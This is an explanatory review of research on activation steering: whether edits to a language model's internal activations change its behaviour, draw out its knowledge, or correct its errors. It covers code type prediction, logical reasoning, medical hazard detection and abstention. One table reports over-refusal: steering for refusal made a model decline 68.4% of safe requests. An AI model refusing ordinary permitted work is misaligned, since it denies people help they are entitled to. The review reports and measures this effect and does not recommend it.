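An edit can control a model's answers without improving them. For example, the J-lens swaps changed Claude's answer about how many legs a web-spinning animal has from the correct eight to six. Making answers more accurate is harder, because the edit has to work on many new questions whose answers the researcher doesn't know.

### Behavior, knowledge and ability

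People edit activations for at least three reasons, which they often confuse. They may want to change a model's behavior, such as how often it refuses requests. They may want to draw out knowledge it already has, for instance when it names Australia's capital correctly if asked plainly but gets it wrong if the question is misleading. Or they may want to give it an ability it doesn't show under any prompt.

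A single steering vector is unlikely to add much ability. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, point out that if a layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W and adds a constant b, steering only changes the constant:

W(h + λa) + b = Wh + (b + λWa)

Adding a steering vector leaves all the weights in W unchanged. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the vector takes up less than 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for the small set of weights that a common finetuning method adds. The vector can change which of the model's existing computations are active, but it has little capacity to add new ones.

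Some benchmarks mix these aims. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, so a model can raise its score by becoming more skeptical, without learning any facts. Kenneth Li and colleagues used this benchmark in 2023 to test inference-time intervention, an early method for making answers more truthful. They found the attention heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted those outputs in the direction associated with true answers as the model generated its answers. The truthfulness score of Alpaca, a finetuned Llama model, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This showed that an edit could make a model repeat far fewer misconceptions, but it is weaker evidence that edits can correct errors in general.

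### What a fair test has to count

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and an edit corrects a share c of its wrong answers but spoils a share s of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)c − ps

If an edit corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, accuracy rises by 8.5 percentage points for a model that was right half the time but falls by 0.7 points for one that was right 90% of the time, because the more accurate model has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. A study that counts only corrected errors therefore can't show whether an edit improves accuracy.

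The test questions also have to be separate from those used to compute the vector and choose its layer and strength. Researchers should compare the vector with a random direction, because a model sometimes finds two answers almost equally likely, and any disturbance can then change which one it gives. They should also compare it with prompting and finetuning, since an edit has little practical use if a sentence of instructions works better. In AxBench, prompting was better than every kind of edit at making a model write about a topic.

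### Correcting type predictions in code

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that an edit can draw out knowledge. Lucchetti and Guha studied type prediction, in which a model states what kind of value a variable in a program holds, such as a whole number or a piece of text. They took programs for which a model predicted the right type, then renamed variables and types or deleted other type labels, one change at a time, until the model got it wrong. None of these changes affects what the program does. In one case, giving a variable a meaningless name changed the prediction from "dict", a standard Python type, to "Repository", a type the model had made up.

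The steering vector was the average activation just before the predicted type in the original programs, minus the same average in the altered ones. Lucchetti and Guha added it at five neighboring layers and tested it on 100 other altered programs for each of five models. With all kinds of changes mixed together, steering in the middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of the errors in TypeScript programs, depending on the model. When only the names of types had changed, it corrected up to 80%. A random vector did poorly, and putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

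The vector can't simply have contained the answers. No type was the right answer more than four times in a test set, so a vector that always favored the same type could have corrected at most 4% of the errors. Vectors computed from TypeScript programs worked nearly as well on Python programs, and vice versa, although the two languages look quite different. Evidently the models could still infer the types, but the unfamiliar names caused them to predict the wrong ones.

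However, the test sets contained only programs that the model had got wrong, so accuracy could only go up, and the tests did not measure how many correct predictions the vector would have spoiled. The comparison with prompting also used each vector's best result, which favors steering. Steering was less useful when the wrong answer was just vague, such as "any", a type that allows every value. The more often a model's wrong answers still passed an automatic type check, the fewer of them steering corrected (correlation −0.69).

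### Editing only when it is likely to help

Misleading content can also affect reasoning. Consider the argument "All roses need water, and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. *Mitigating content effects on reasoning in language models through fine-grained activation steering* (Valentino, Kim and Dalal, 2026) used such arguments to test whether steering could make models judge logic separately from plausibility. A fixed edit reduced the influence of plausibility in some models but not in others. For the others, the researchers chose the steering settings for each input based on the examples with the most similar activations. In the best case, this raised formal reasoning accuracy by 15 percentage points.

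Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, calculate the strength of each edit from a probe. Their method, MERA, fits a linear probe w to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the right answer. If the predicted error w · h is above a threshold α, MERA makes the smallest edit that brings it down to α:

h_new = h + [(α − w · h) / |w|²] w

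Suppose the probe is (0.3, 0.4) and the activation is (2, 0.5), so the predicted error is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.3, the edit adds −2 times the probe, or (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation, (1.4, −0.3), has a predicted error of 0.3. If the predicted error had been 0.2, MERA would have left the activation unchanged.

Reducing the predicted error need not reduce the real one, so Hedström and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of N questions with known answers. They try K thresholds and accept one only if it raises accuracy by more than

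√(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

where δ is the accepted risk of a false success, which they set to 1%. With ten thresholds and 1,000 questions, accuracy has to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, a rise of 2 points is enough. If no threshold passes, MERA does not edit the model at all. The guarantee applies only to new questions from the same source as the calibration questions.

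Hedström and colleagues found that MERA improved accuracy more than earlier steering methods did across several datasets and model families. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA is mainly for tasks with labeled answers and doesn't directly apply to open-ended writing.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that it is important to know when not to edit. It made a model refuse more unsafe requests by holding one feature at a high value, either for every prompt or only for prompts that a classifier labeled unsafe.

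| Measure | No steering | Always steering | Steering only on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy on GSM8k (math problems) | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

Constant steering roughly halved the model's accuracy on questions unrelated to safety. Selective steering avoided this mainly by leaving the model's activations unedited on those questions, so it preserved accuracy but did little to improve it.

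### Eighteen tasks

Cui and Chen compared the effects of steering on behavior and ability in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They automated the method so that it needs only a set of questions with known answers. In one version, they collected the questions that a model got wrong and subtracted the average activation for its wrong answers from the average for the right ones. For example, "What is the capital of France? Paris" would go into the average for right answers and "What is the capital of France? London" into the average for wrong ones. They chose the layer and strength on a validation set and measured accuracy on new questions.

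Fifteen of the 18 tasks tested behavior. Vectors based on a model's own right and wrong answers raised accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on questions about social bias, 5.2 on moral judgments, and 34.8 on TruthfulQA and a test of sycophancy. The other three tasks tested knowledge and reasoning, using two sets of science questions and a law school admission test. A DeepSeek model improved on these by up to 7.2, 6.6 and 2.6 points, but the other two models showed little or no consistent gain.

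On the behavior tasks, steering also helped when the prompt already included ten worked examples, adding an average of 17.0 points on TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and about 3 points on bias and on morality. On TruthfulQA, a steered model beat a finetuned version of the same model by 14 to 22 points. Cui and Chen tested only one publicly available finetuned model, so they don't claim that steering is better than finetuning in general.

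For 13 of the 15 behavior tasks, steering lowered accuracy on MMLU by less than 2 points. The average loss was larger for the two tasks with the largest gains, at 13 points for TruthfulQA and 21 for sycophancy. Very strong edits caused much of this loss, but weaker ones still lowered accuracy by about 9 points on average. The edits that best stopped models from repeating misconceptions also made them worse at answering ordinary factual questions, which is a reason to see TruthfulQA as partly a test of behavior.

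### Other models and other inputs

Researchers often test new steering methods on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of certain attention heads on prompts with examples. A task vector is a whole activation from such a prompt. Da Silva and colleagues inserted these vectors into prompts without examples for 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, translating words and naming capitals. The table shows how often the vectors achieved at least half, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples.

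| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These figures show the best case, since the researchers reported the best settings for each combination of model and task. With default settings, function vectors came close to the effect of five examples in only a fifth of the combinations. The search also cast doubt on the idea that a few attention heads store the task. For naming capitals, the vector for one Mistral model had no effect until it included about 10% of the model's heads, and accuracy kept rising until it included half of them.

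The third method, DoLa, changes the output probabilities instead of the activations. It compares the final prediction with a logit-lens prediction from an earlier layer and favors words whose probability rose between the two. On one measure of TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, but it made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. DoLa assumes that facts emerge gradually across the layers. But in several of these models, right and wrong answers became more probable at the same layer, so comparing the layers does little to identify the right answer.

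Results also vary between inputs. Tan and colleagues found that the same steering vector affected some inputs much more than others, and that some behaviors hardly responded at all. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found that vectors with the intended effect on average often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, perhaps because the average of very different directions suits none of the inputs well.

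### The medical triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether edits could stop language models from missing medical hazards. The test set had 400 short case descriptions and patient messages, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and missed 79. Yet a linear probe on its activations at layer 23 distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtracted the detection rate from the AUROC and described the result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

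That comparison overstates the gap because the two percentages measure different things. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the cases, while the 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it flags at one cutoff. A model could rank every case perfectly, for an AUROC of 100%, and still have a sensitivity of 45% if it flagged only the 65 most serious cases. Accuracy is a fairer comparison: the probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly and the model 70.3%, a gap of 26 percentage points.

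Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with medical knowledge. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, 132 of them hazardous. The other 200 were real patient messages, only 12 of them hazardous. A classifier that used only the source of each case would be 80% accurate, with an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already had an AUROC of 96% at layer 0, which suggests that much of the difference lies in the wording.

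The 45.1% is also too low, because the researchers counted a hazard as caught only if the response contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". The prompt told the model that it was assisting a care coordinator, so it often advised contacting the patient's provider instead. When responses are scored with a better list of phrases, the model caught 105 of the 144 hazards.

Basu and colleagues tried several kinds of edit to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model whose predictions pass through 33,732 labeled concepts that a person can turn up or down. The others used Qwen. For two of these, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the hazards Qwen had missed from the average for those it had caught, then added the difference at layer 22 or 23. The figures for Steerling cover only the cases that physicians wrote.

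| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
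| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The best edit would raise the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80. This is a real benefit if it holds up, but the test has serious weaknesses. The researchers computed the vector from the same 144 cases they tested it on. They ran no random control at strength 10, although the result at strength 5 suggests that the direction matters. They also did not report how many new false alarms the edit caused among the 256 harmless cases. Without that number, the table would show all 79 misses corrected and no new errors even if a vector made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone.

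The list of phrases is another problem, because about half of the 79 "missed" hazards were cases in which Qwen had recommended action in words that weren't on the list. An edit could therefore turn a miss into a success merely by changing "the patient's provider" to "your doctor". Basu and colleagues argue that the list's errors affect edited and unedited responses equally, but these errors could make the edit look more effective than it was. On the other hand, the net gain was still rising at the highest strength tested, so a stronger edit might have done better.

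The result for the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about such methods in general. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, whereas others commonly use hundreds of millions or more. About 1,455 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse. Setting 20 features to new values did not change the classification of any hazard, even when the features were random. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but it is at least as likely that the features were poor or the edit was too weak.

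### Why a direction that reads well may edit badly

Part of the explanation is statistical. In the earlier example of true statements in formal and informal wording, the best probe for truth was (1, −1), but the truth direction itself was (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the whole range of directions between two such extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

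Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the two classes, I is the identity matrix, and λ determines how much the covariance matters. In the example, Δμ is (4, 0) and every entry of Σ is 1, so w points along (1 + λ, −1). When λ is close to zero, w is the best probe. When λ is 1, w points along (2, −1), and as λ grows, its direction approaches that of the difference of means.

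Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 such directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each edit until all of them had the same average effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But on TruthfulQA, adding the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as adding the difference of means did.

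For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so how much worse a probe steers depends on the concept. In both cases, the most effective steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

A direction may also track a concept without containing what the model needs to answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested two sparse autoencoder features that track whether the small model Gemma 2 2B recognizes a name. Steering strongly with the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting it to a high value that it reaches in ordinary text raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

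One experiment tested whether the "known" feature affects accuracy. The model answered questions about things with several names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called "BFP4F". It was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the rare-name question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full difference. Copying only the "known" feature lowered it by 0.2 points, so the facts the model needs to answer must lie elsewhere in the activation.

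Not all features fail this way. Che and Li ran similar tests on a set of 147 features for whether a subject is singular or plural. Copying these features' ordinary values from one sentence into another reproduced about 95% of the difference in the model's preferred verb form.

Correcting errors is also difficult because every question has its own right answer. Suppose a model answers "London" for the capital of France and "Mars" for the largest planet. One correction has to move the activation from London toward Paris, and the other from Mars toward Jupiter. Averaging many such corrections cancels most of what is specific to each question and leaves what right answers have in common. Adding this average to the model's activations might make it more careful, but can't supply the right answer to a particular question.

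In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) found that editing activations did not improve accuracy on medical exam questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and looked for wrong answers to questions the model got right at least six times. A probe could partly distinguish these errors from other errors. But when Liu tested 29 ways of steering the activations on 1,273 questions, accuracy barely changed, and the same was true of nine ways tested in a Qwen model. Taking the most common of the ten answers, without any edit, raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

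According to Liu, the direction for these errors also carries information the model needs for the task. About 88% of it overlapped with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. However, the probe was only 71.6% accurate, and always choosing the more common kind of error would have been right 66.7% of the time. So the study doesn't show what removing a direction would do for errors that a probe can identify reliably.

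### Replacing errors with "I don't know"

One direction can produce "I don't know" because, unlike a correction, that response is the same for every question. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. They sampled several answers to each question and grouped the wrong answers by how consistently the model repeated them. Then they steered the model along the difference between its mean activations on questions it never got right and on questions it got right at least once.

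| Change after steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became "I don't know" | +44 points | +30 points | +18 points |
| Confident errors that became "I don't know" | +5 points | +4 points | +2 points |
| Right answers that became "I don't know" | +7 points | +3 points | +1 point |

A random direction with the same effect on unrelated text raised the first figure by only 7, 9 and 1 points. In Gemma, steering replaced about 70 wrong answers in these two groups with "I don't know" and lost 5 of 644 right ones. This is worthwhile for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one, though it slightly lowers the share of questions the model answers correctly.

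Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer. Among wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one other sample, steering corrected 11% in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. The random direction corrected 6% in Llama, and 6% and 9% in the other two. These groups contained only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences between the two directions could easily be due to chance.

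A probe can also limit the loss of right answers by selecting which questions to steer. In Llama, steering only the questions the probe flagged reduced the loss from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. In all three models, this selective steering replaced more of the uncertain errors than steering every question more weakly did, when both lost the same number of right answers. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* instead trains the effect of steering into the weights, so that the model answers the questions it can answer correctly and abstains on the rest, with no need to edit its activations.
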